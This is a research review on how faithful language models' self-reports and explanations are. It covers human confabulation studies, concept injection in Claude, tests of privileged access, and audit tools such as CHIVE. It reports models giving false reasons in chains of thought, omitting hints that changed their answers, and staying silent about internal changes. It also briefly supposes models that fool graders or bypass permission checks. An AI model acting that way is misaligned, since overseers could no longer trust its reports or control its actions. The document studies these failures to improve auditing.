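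## Self-reports compared with known internal states

When researchers know part of what is happening inside a model, they can ask the model about it and compare its answer with what they know. Psychologists made similar comparisons decades earlier by influencing people's choices and then asking them why they made them.

### People's reasons for their choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked directly whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said no.

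In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon", which made them more likely to answer "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. On average, the word pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

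People also reported influences that had no effect. Among readers of a passage from a novel about a child's death, 86% said a description of the baby's messy crib had increased the emotional impact. Readers whose version left out the description found the passage just as moving.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their decisions by judging which causes are plausible, rather than by remembering how they decided. If so, an outsider should give much the same explanations. To test this, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had participants read a long job application and rate the applicant on four qualities. The researchers varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee during the interview. Participants then reported how each fact had affected each rating. A separate group of observers, who never saw the application, guessed how such facts would affect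 someone's judgement.

| Quality rated | Correlation between participants' reports and observers' guesses | Correlation between participants' reports and the real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Likeability | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants were right about intelligence, but the observers were just as accurate (0.98), presumably because everyone knows that good academic results make a person seem intelligent. Nisbett and Wilson therefore argued that a correct report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer given a general description of the situation.

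The table is weaker evidence than it looks, because each correlation compares group averages for only five facts. Averaging would hide any private knowledge that differed between participants. Later critics objected to the statistical tests in several of these studies, and a reanalysis of the job-application data found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own mental processes. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also asked their questions after people had decided, so the results don't show what someone could report if interrupted while deciding.

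Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individual people giving false reasons. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants immediately noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%). Including swaps they said afterwards they had noticed, the figure was no more than 26%. Participants were no better at noticing when the two faces looked very different.

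The researchers call this choice blindness. Raters who did not know which photographs had been swapped found the explanations for swapped and unswapped photographs equally confident, detailed and emotional. Some participants cited a feature that only the wrong photograph had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, so it cannot have been the reason for their choice. Others described the face they had originally preferred, so some of the reasons given after a swap were true.

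Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swap but were too embarrassed to mention it. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that the effect persists when researchers account for attention, engagement and social pressure. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), Hall and colleagues swapped jams and teas after people had tasted or smelled them. Participants detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

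These experiments show that people can fluently explain a choice they did not make. It is harder to say how often they invent reasons for their real choices, especially choices that matter more to them than which face or jam they prefer.

### Changing a model's state and asking about it

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 resembles the shoppers' answers. It described carrying the one and did not mention its lookup table. Someone who had never examined Claude would have guessed the same method, because schools teach it. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, Claude's answer would not have been evidence of introspection even if it had been correct.

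A better test is to change the model's internal state and see whether its report changes too. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with a method called concept injection. To find the pattern for a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded the model's activation just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words:

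pattern for bread = activation for "bread" − average activation for other words

Lindsey then added this pattern, at various strengths, to the activations at one layer while the model was answering a different question.

Researchers told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into it and asked whether it detected one. An answer counted as a success only if the model said yes before mentioning the concept, named the right concept, and stayed coherent.

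Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the layer and strength that worked best, and most other Claude models did worse. Opus 4.1 never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one, though with that many trials the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 3%. All of these models predate Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer ones may perform differently.

Lindsey tested whether the injected patterns made Claude more likely to say yes to any question by injecting them while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. Claude did not say yes more often. The patterns might also have pushed Claude towards mentioning the concept, with claiming to detect a thought being the easiest way to do so. Lindsey therefore tried a prompt that told Claude to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Claude still detected the injected concept in 18% of 50 trials.

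In some failures, the injected concept affected Claude's answer, but Claude did not report detecting it. With "ocean" injected, Claude answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Success also depended on explaining the experiment to Claude. When Lindsey asked only whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that Claude had noticed the injection.

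Lindsey sets four conditions for a self-report to count as introspective:

| Condition | What it requires | A report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The report is true | A model claims to know something it doesn't know |
| Grounding | The report depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different report | A model correctly calls itself a transformer, but only because it learned to say so in training |
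| Internality | The state affects the report inside the model, without passing through text the model has already written | A model sees that its earlier answers were strange and concludes that someone has manipulated it |
| Metacognitive representation | The model represents the fact that it is in the state, and does not just turn the state into words | An injected pattern for "love" makes the model complete the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love" |

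Concept injection tests accuracy and grounding directly, because the researcher causes the state and knows what it is. Requiring the model to report that it detects an injected thought before it names the concept helps test internality. The evidence for the fourth condition is indirect. A model seems to need to represent a thought as unexpected in order to report noticing an unexpected thought, but Lindsey did not identify such a representation inside Claude.

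Even when a model names the right concept, the rest of its answer may be mostly confabulation. Claude compared the injected concept "algorithms" to a light coming on in a dark room full of tools. As with a planted secret word, the experiment can confirm only that Claude detected and named the right concept.

In another experiment, which resembles the card trick with the photographs, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's response and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before that word, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Claude's judgment therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as on how odd the word looked. This also means that an injected internal state can lead a model to claim an intention it never had.

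### What an injected thought tells the model

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model could pass Lindsey's test by detecting only that something is unusual. The original experiment cannot distinguish this from detecting a change to the activations, because the two always occur together.

Researchers following up on a study of injected thoughts in Claude added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but they left its activations unchanged. The Claude model from the original study is not accessible outside Anthropic, so they tested models with public weights. When the only possible answers were an injected thought or no injected thought, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B gave results much like Claude's. But they also often reported an injected thought when the researchers had changed only the prompt. When the researchers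 added a third possible answer, a manipulated prompt, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

So these models could not reliably tell where the disturbance came from. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this does not rule out introspection, since a system could monitor its own states without knowing what caused them. A person can notice a tune in their head without knowing what put it there. An overseer could still use such reports as a warning, but they do not prove that someone has altered the model's activations.

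Detecting something unusual would not by itself explain how Claude named the right concept. But the injected pattern makes related words more likely, so once Claude had said yes, it might have named the concept without inspecting the thought's content.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments by Ji-An and colleagues, who had computed labels from a model's activations on sentences about everyday actions, some of them unethical. After seeing some labeled examples, the model had to predict the labels of new sentences. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words did at least as well as the model. In a related test, Singh and colleagues computed labels unrelated to what the sentences meant, and the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label. The model could therefore have succeeded in the original experiments by finding what the sentences had in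 common, without using any special information about its own activations.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, asked models to locate an injected concept, a harder task than saying whether something had changed. They showed each model ten labelled words or word fragments and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to answer with the right label or "none". The text was the same with and without an injection, and the researchers scored only the first token of the answer so that the model could not get clues from its own writing.

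On average, the three models named the right position in 44–66% of trials with an injection, compared with 10% for random guessing among the positions. They correctly answered "none" in 63–89% of trials without one. These figures are for concepts that had worked well in earlier trials, and they average over large differences. With one set of shuffled labels, Llama-3.1-8B answered "none" in only 13% of trials without an injection.

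A general sense that something is unusual would not be enough to find where the researchers had injected the concept. The models also did badly when the researchers wrote the concept's name at that position instead of injecting it, or injected a random pattern of the same size. These results partly answer Singh and colleagues' objection, though the models did not have to name the concept or recognise a manipulated prompt.

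Zou and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model that produced the answers, focusing on attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. In the middle layers, they found groups of 32 "gate" heads that affected whether the model reported a change. One or two "router" heads in a later layer affected which position it named.

To separate the two roles, the researchers set the gate heads to their outputs from an injection at one position and the router heads to their outputs from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38–40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3–5%. Setting the gate heads to their outputs from a run without an injection suppressed reports, even when the router heads contained information about the position. A model can therefore contain information about a change without reporting it, so an answer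 of "none" is weak evidence that nothing happened.

How accurately the models located a concept depended less on the size of the disturbance than on how well it matched the gate heads' query vectors. Concepts that the models located more accurately changed the heads' key vectors only 1.08–1.22 times as much, but those changes matched the query vectors 1.2–1.8 times as strongly.

### Whether a model knows itself better than others do

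Nisbett and Wilson's requirement that a report be more accurate than an observer's guess has become a test for language models. A model has privileged access if it has information about itself that an outsider with the same behavioural data lacks. Researchers usually give a second model the same data and compare how well each predicts or explains the first model.

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues found that trained models predicted their own behaviour better than other models that had the same information. Singh and colleagues explain that a model can do this by simulating itself: when asked how it would answer a question, it can work out the answer and report it. An outsider cannot run the same computation, so the model can have an advantage without observing its own reasoning.

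Song and colleagues (2025), who tested models' reports about their own knowledge of language, were more sceptical. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) describes the models' apparent advantage in predicting themselves as largely an effect of similarity, since another model that resembles them also predicts them well.

In a second paper, Song and colleagues proposed a stricter definition, which requires a self-report to be more reliable than anything an outsider could achieve with the same amount of computation or less. For example, a model might correctly report a high "temperature", the setting that controls how random its choice of words is, by noticing that its own writing is erratic. The setting did cause the report, but the report doesn't meet the definition because anyone reading the text could have reached the same conclusion.

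*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* found that, after training, a model had a clear advantage over a different model in predicting its own behavior. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same examples of how Qwen3-8B behaved. In one task, the models predicted how replacing some of Qwen's activations would affect its output. In the other, they predicted whether removing a hint from a question would change Qwen's answer, and to what.

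| Model making the predictions about Qwen | Replaced activations | Removed hints |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The untrained Qwen model answered most of these questions incorrectly. It rarely predicted that removing the hint would change its answer, which resembles the way models leave hints out of their written reasoning.

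A third task suggests the advantage comes from similarity. The researchers trained several models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B and scored the descriptions out of 100. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 on its own features, but its predecessor Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 and a version trained to follow instructions scored 77.1. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The larger Llama-3.1-70B improved from 63.9 to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a map between its activations and those of Llama-3.1-8B.

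A model may explain itself well because it can easily interpret activations like its own, and a closely related model can often do the same. An overseer could then use the related model instead of relying on the first model's self-reports. The tests with hints and replaced activations compared Qwen with only one other model, which was unrelated, so they cannot show whether a closely related model would have explained Qwen as well as Qwen did.

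Self-explanation also needed less data. When trained on less than 1% of the features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71–89% of its final performance, depending on the measure, compared with 24–66% for Qwen. But these gains came from training on specific kinds of questions, and an August 2026 test of unplanned behaviour found no evidence of privileged access.

### Correct reports that bypass the state

Training a model to give correct reports does not guarantee that the reports are grounded. Suppose a neuron is active whenever a text is in French, and researchers train a model to report how active that neuron is. The model might learn to check whether the text is in French and never use the neuron itself. Its reports would be accurate on ordinary text. But if the researchers set the neuron's activity to zero during a French passage, the model would still report high activity.

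Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* that ordinary training often produces this kind of shortcut, which they call causal bypass. They trained small models to report the activity of single neurons, the weights of attention heads and the activity of sparse autoencoder features. The reports closely matched the natural values on new text, but when the researchers replaced a value, the reports often did not reflect the new one. Reports on neurons near the input tracked replaced values better in some positions, with correlations of up to 0.86. Reports on neurons in later layers were mostly no better than chance unless the activity came at the very end of the text.

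Tang and colleagues then included replaced values in the training. The model minimised a combination of three terms:

training loss = w × error on natural values + (1 − w) × error on replaced values + penalty for changing the model's normal behaviour

where w is between 0 and 1. This removed most of the bypass. It also made reports of natural values more accurate on unfamiliar material, such as text in Bengali, where a shortcut learned from English web pages would be less likely to work.

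The improvement carried over to other positions in the text but not to neurons or layers left out of the training, so it can't yet help an auditor who doesn't know which part of the model to ask about. The researchers also asked about sparse autoencoder features by their written labels, hoping the labels' meaning would help the model generalise. The models could then report the natural activity of new features but not changes to it, so they were probably inferring from the text whether the label applied. Tang and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about other methods that train models only on correct explanations, because a model might learn to produce those without basing them on its internal state.

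Atkinson and colleagues tested for grounding by checking whether a model's behaviour and its report of that behaviour have the same internal causes. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters. One character, Gregor Samsa, chose between washing machines that differed in price, noise and other attributes. The researchers randomly set how much each character cared about each attribute, so neither the model nor an observer could guess the preferences from common sense. The model learned these preferences only from examples of choices. In separate conversations, the researchers asked it how heavily it weighed each attribute.

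Early in training, the model's choices already correlated at 0.82 with the preferences the researchers had set, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. The model learned to describe its preferences accurately without being trained to do so.

Even before this training, most of the Qwen models that Atkinson and colleagues tried described their choices better than chance. The researchers suspect that common sense guided both the choices and the reports. If so, these reports resemble the participants' correct reports about intelligence in the job-application study, which observers could match without special access.

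To test whether the accurate reports were grounded, Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of adapters (small sets of extra weights) on new characters. In each pair, one adapter worked with the early version of the model, which reported its preferences inaccurately, and the other with the later version, which reported them accurately. The researchers estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the model's choices and to its reports, then measured how similar the two sets of contributions were. The average similarity was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones.

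To check whether the same weights produced both the choices and the reports, researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The models that reported accurately needed only one-eighth to one-twelfth as many parts as the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. This supports the idea that the same weights produced both.

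An auditor could in principle use this method without understanding the report, but it is not yet reliable enough to judge a single model. The similarity scores varied widely, and the scores of accurate and inaccurate reporters overlapped. Every accurate reporter also used the later version of the model, so something else about the longer training might have increased the similarity.

Another experiment makes that explanation somewhat less likely. Qwen3-14B normally reported these preferences badly, but its reports became much more accurate when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. This suggests a model can report a preference more easily if it stores the preference early enough for later layers to put into words.

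Some models that reported accurately still had low similarity scores. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer through a process unrelated to how it made its choices.

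## Explanations tested on unplanned behaviour

A made-up explanation that happens to be correct could still help an overseer who only wants to know what a model will do next. To test this, researchers show a person or another language model an input, the model's answer and an explanation, and ask what the model would do if the input changed. Then they run the model on the changed input and compare the result with the prediction. Counterfactual simulatability is how well the explanation helps the person or language model predict correctly.

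Researchers can run this test without knowing the true cause of the behaviour, so it works on behaviour that nobody planted. It also works for all four kinds of explanation, because each implies that some changes to the input would affect the output. For example, a feature label suggests which edits to the input would switch the feature off, and if the feature matters to the output, those edits should change it.

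### Early tests of prediction

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, were the first to apply this test to explanations that models write in their own words. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to give the same answer about penguins. The researchers measured how often such expectations were correct:

precision = correct predictions ÷ edited questions for which the explanation implied an answer

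If a model says that all birds can fly and also answers that penguins can fly, its explanation is precise because it matches the model's behaviour, even though it is false about birds. GPT-4 gave a sensible but imprecise explanation when asked whether it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca. It answered yes and explained that people in Morocco rarely eat pork, but it answered no when asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there.

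On yes-or-no questions that took several steps of reasoning, the explanations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of 77–84%. Precision was almost uncorrelated with how plausible people found the explanations (about 0.02). The raters agreed with each other much more (0.38), so noise in their ratings does not account for the result. Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people could predict the answers without an explanation, so it is unclear how much the explanations contributed.

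*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) included that comparison. Its yes-or-no questions cover subjects such as hiring decisions and power seeking, and often have no agreed right answer. GPT-4 read ten similar questions with a model's answers and explanations, then predicted how likely that model was to answer yes to a new question. Some of the new questions contained phrases that had not appeared in the examples.

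The researchers tried four kinds of explanation: the model's own reasoning, lists of important words from two saliency methods, and similar questions that the model had answered differently. None reliably improved predictions over a control that showed the same ten answers without explanations.

GPT-4 predicted better when it had a good explanation. The researchers replaced the model with a simple formula and described the formula's behaviour in words, which reduced the prediction error from 0.54 to 0.30. Revealing the formula's weights reduced it to 0.16. Ten people who predicted some of the real models' answers showed no clear overall benefit from the explanations either. But the models had only 3 and 7 billion parameters, so the failure of their written reasoning is weak evidence about current models.

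### When self-explanations help

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a user study in which 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. There were 100 questions of each of seven types, so the gain in accuracy is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. Some of the extra confidence may come from seeing each question a second time.

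The participants' notes suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule that applied directly to the follow-up question. In other cases, a convincing but irrelevant detail misled people. One participant read that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that it would consider police officers to be in danger.

Language models gained much more from the same kind of explanation. Accuracy improved by about 31 percentage points when a weaker model made the predictions and by about 15 when a stronger one did. But on questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so its gains are a poor guide to what people would learn.

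The most favourable results come from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, to make decisions about people in existing datasets, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Instead of writing artificial edits, they used another real record that differed in one or two details. Five language models predicted the decision about the second person with and without the explanation of the first decision. The researchers then calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

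normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

A rise in accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, is a normalised gain of 30%, because it removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error. Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains of 11–37%. Gains varied widely by subject, from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that its principle was not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions.

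Much of the benefit did not depend on the model explaining itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 2–4 percentage points, from 30–36% to 28–33%. They attribute this difference to privileged access. But the outside models had not learned from examples of the first model's behaviour, and doing so might have closed the gap.

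*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) later put saliency scores and self-explanations through the same test. Three models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The researchers turned the saliency scores into sentences so that GPT-5-mini could read them.

| Explanation | Improvement in exact predictions, in percentage points |
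|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Saliency results that GPT-4o-mini reworded more fluently | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Rewriting the saliency results more fluently did not make them more useful, although the rewrite was limited to one sentence and may have lost information. The large gain from chains of thought comes partly from a better understanding of the passage. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. In one example, the reasoning already states that the passage does not mention the institution in the new question, which nearly reveals the answer.

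### Finding behaviour that nobody planned

In these studies, researchers chose the questions in advance. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues started with odd behaviour in ordinary use and then looked for its causes. Their automated system, CHIVE, takes prompts mostly from real chatbot conversations and collects 30 responses to each from the model under study. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags any unexpected behaviour that appears in at least 30% of them. It then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour, changing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs in new responses.

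In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function takes a random number from 0 up to but not including 1, multiplies it by the first value, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma described the range as 2 to 9 or made an equivalent mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the two values "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30.

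The investigator concluded from other edits that the names had misled Gemma. When the values were named "upper" and "lower", which also suggest a range, Gemma was wrong 57% of the time. Removing the rest of the script made little difference, which ruled out the surrounding code as the cause. Adding a comment that explained what the two values did only reduced the error rate from 87% to 73%.

Karvonen and colleagues test explanations only against the measured effects of edits, not against such conclusions, which are uncertain because the investigator may have missed other causes. They count an edit as effective if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and ineffective if it changed it by 15 or less, and they exclude edits in between. Renaming the values to "a" and "b" was effective, because it changed the error rate by 83 points. The ineffective edits are hard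 to dismiss at a glance, because the investigator had thought each one promising enough to try.

CHIVE also found false reasons in chains of thought without planting a hint. Researchers prompted Qwen3-8B to write a story about two shows from a list of 14. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. But the show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

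### Tools that did not improve predictions

The researchers used these edits to test three tools that had helped in auditing exercises with planted causes: activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders. An AI agent read the conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of the tools up to five times.

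The table shows results for 1,294 edits to Gemma's prompts. The score measures how well an agent separated effective edits from ineffective ones, and guessing would score 0.5.

| What the agent could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With a natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
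| With a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any agent's predictions, and two tools made Gemini's considerably worse. The tools did not help with Qwen3-8B either, with or without visible reasoning. Allowing more tool calls made no difference, nor did having another AI model spend a night improving the instructions.

The agents did take the tools into account. With Gemma's misread function, for example, the autoencoder's description mentioned a random integer "between min and max", which helped the agent recognise that the names were misleading. In another case, Gemma had to look up the goals of a streamer the user had not named, so it filled in "xqc". The descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the agent concluded that Gemma had thought of one. Gemma had actually copied a default value from an unrelated part of the prompt, which the agent that read only the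 conversation had noticed.

The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The natural language autoencoder made Opus predict more often that an edit would have no effect, which lowered its accuracy from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and raised it from 74% to 81% on those that didn't.

Karvonen and colleagues think the tools failed because their output rarely connects a cause to its effect. The output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour itself, but an agent could already see both in the conversation. A language model judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 effective edits. This would also explain why the tools do better with planted causes. A secret word stands out in the activations because it appears nowhere in the prompt, whereas the cause of an unplanned behaviour is often visible there.

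The activations may not contain the connection, in which case researchers would have to examine the model's weights or circuits. The activations may also contain it, but current tools may be unable to extract it. The agents could not change the activations, because that would come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. Some outcomes may be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so nobody knows how high a perfect tool would score.

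### What the result means for audits

Anthropic mostly uses these tools where no simple edit can check the answer. Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of the behaviours CHIVE found were fairly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. A model that writes code to fool a grader may more distinctly represent what it is doing, which would make the tools more useful. The researchers still find it discouraging that the tools did not help in easier cases.

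Audits also often make claims about what a model believed, such as that it knew its code was concealing misbehaviour. Detecting such a state could be valuable even if it does not help predict the effect of an edit. But claims about belief often imply a prediction. If a model bypasses a permission check and an auditor reports that it considered this legitimate, the report is reassuring only if the model would have respected the check had it thought the bypass illegitimate. Karvonen and colleagues would treat causal claims from these tools as suggestive until someone tests them with an intervention. They also recommend that auditors separate what only the tool revealed from what anyone could have read in the conversation.

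Defenders argue that the tools are for suggesting explanations, which people can then test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four cases where a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour, including the one where Claude answered English prompts in Russian. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the autoencoder's suggested cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. A tool could still help an auditor who is searching thousands of conversations and has not yet found a behaviour to explain.

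### Training models to predict the effects of edits

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's experiments to train two models to answer yes-or-no questions about whether a particular edit would change their own behaviour. Opus had run the experiments on the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, but the larger one, Qwen3.5-397B, ran them on itself. This makes it less likely that the larger model just learned to copy a more capable one.

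The training also improved answers about hint experiments, which it had not included. Before training, when asked whether removing a hint would change its answer, Qwen3-8B almost always said yes. Afterwards, when the hint was a user's opinion about a personal dispute, it said yes in 82% of cases where the opinion had changed its answer and 9% where it had not. For hints in exam questions, the figures were 83% and 53%, so it still often said yes when the hint had made no difference. The larger model improved too but still said yes too rarely. On new CHIVE experiments, both models did about as well as Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversations.

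Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The larger model's accuracy at citing a hint only when it had mattered rose from 0.59 to 0.68. Qwen3-8B did not improve. When the hint was a user's opinion, Qwen3-8B almost never cited it before training. Afterwards, it cited the opinion 84% of the time when the opinion had mattered and 82% when it had not. A reader who saw only a few of these explanations might think the model had become more candid.

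The researchers then gave the explanations to five other models and asked them to predict the effects of edits. Explanations from the untrained models did not help. Explanations from the trained models helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate, because the explanations described specific causes confidently and were often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Mayne and colleagues found a more consistent benefit because the models in that study explained decisions based on a short list of facts, whereas CHIVE looks for unusual behaviour in open-ended conversations.

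To test for privileged access, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 examples of how edits affected Qwen, then repeated this with examples about Llama. The two models predicted Qwen's behaviour equally well, and the same was true of Llama's. This conflicts with *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, where Qwen had a clear advantage over the same Llama model at predicting the effect of removing hints. That advantage may be fragile, or the models may need more data to learn the general patterns in such varied behaviour before either can benefit from information about itself.

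### Predictions without mechanisms

An explanation can support good predictions without describing how the model works. Mills and colleagues give the example of a model that usually answers calculus questions correctly. A calculus textbook would help someone predict its answers but contains nothing about the model. Mills and colleagues chose questions without agreed answers partly to avoid this problem. The explanation of Gemma's mistake is limited in the same way, though less severely, since it identifies the names as a cause but doesn't show how they led Gemma to the wrong range.

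A faithful explanation can also fail the test if the reader does not need it. Someone who already suspects that "max" and "min" misled Gemma will predict the effect of renaming them just as well without the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models used as predictors can predict behaviour without using the explanations. The gain therefore depends on the reader as well as the explanation, and a gain of zero does not show that the explanation is false.

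The choice of edits also affects the results. In Hong and Roth's user study, explanations improved accuracy by 6 percentage points when the follow-up question added background facts, but lowered it by 2 points when GPT-3.5 wrote the question.

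## Why readers accept convincing but wrong explanations

GPT-4's explanations made Hong and Roth's participants much more confident in their predictions but hardly more accurate. Psychologists have proposed several reasons why an explanation might convince people without informing them, most of them before language models existed. Some of these reasons are much better supported by evidence than others.

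Nearly all the relevant experiments measure whether people believe a false statement or accept a wrong answer. They are only indirect evidence about how people judge faithfulness, because someone good at spotting wrong answers could still believe every false account of how a model reached a correct answer.

### Judging an explanation by its form

Readers can check the arithmetic in a chain of thought, but they see only the text, not the computation that produced it. They may therefore accept text that only looks like an explanation.

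A famous experiment seemed to show that people accept empty explanations. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) describe asking 120 people who were about to use a university copying machine to let the experimenter go first. Some people heard only the request, while others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person.

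| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% of 15 people | 24% of 25 |
| Empty | 93% of 15 | 24% of 25 |
| Real | 94% of 16 | 42% of 24 |

When the favour was small, an empty reason worked as well as a real one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often respond to the structure of a request and ignore its content, unless agreeing would take some effort.

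The experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) calculates that the rise from 60% to 93% has a standard error of 14 percentage points. The empty reason raised compliance by 33 points more for small favours than for large ones, with a standard error of 19 points.

*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1984) reports three more studies at copying machines, with 220 people in total. People agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were listening to what the experimenter said. The studies did not reproduce Langer's pattern, but Folkes had changed some of the wording and conditions. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much weaker claim than many later writers took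 from the original experiment. These experiments also tested whether people would give up their place at a copier, which they could do without believing the reason they were given.

*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes how Weisberg and colleagues (2008) tested whether irrelevant neuroscience makes explanations more satisfying. Participants read and rated explanations of psychological findings such as the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that people have trouble seeing things from someone else's point of view. A bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. Some versions of the explanations also mentioned that brain scans pointed to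 circuits in the frontal lobe.

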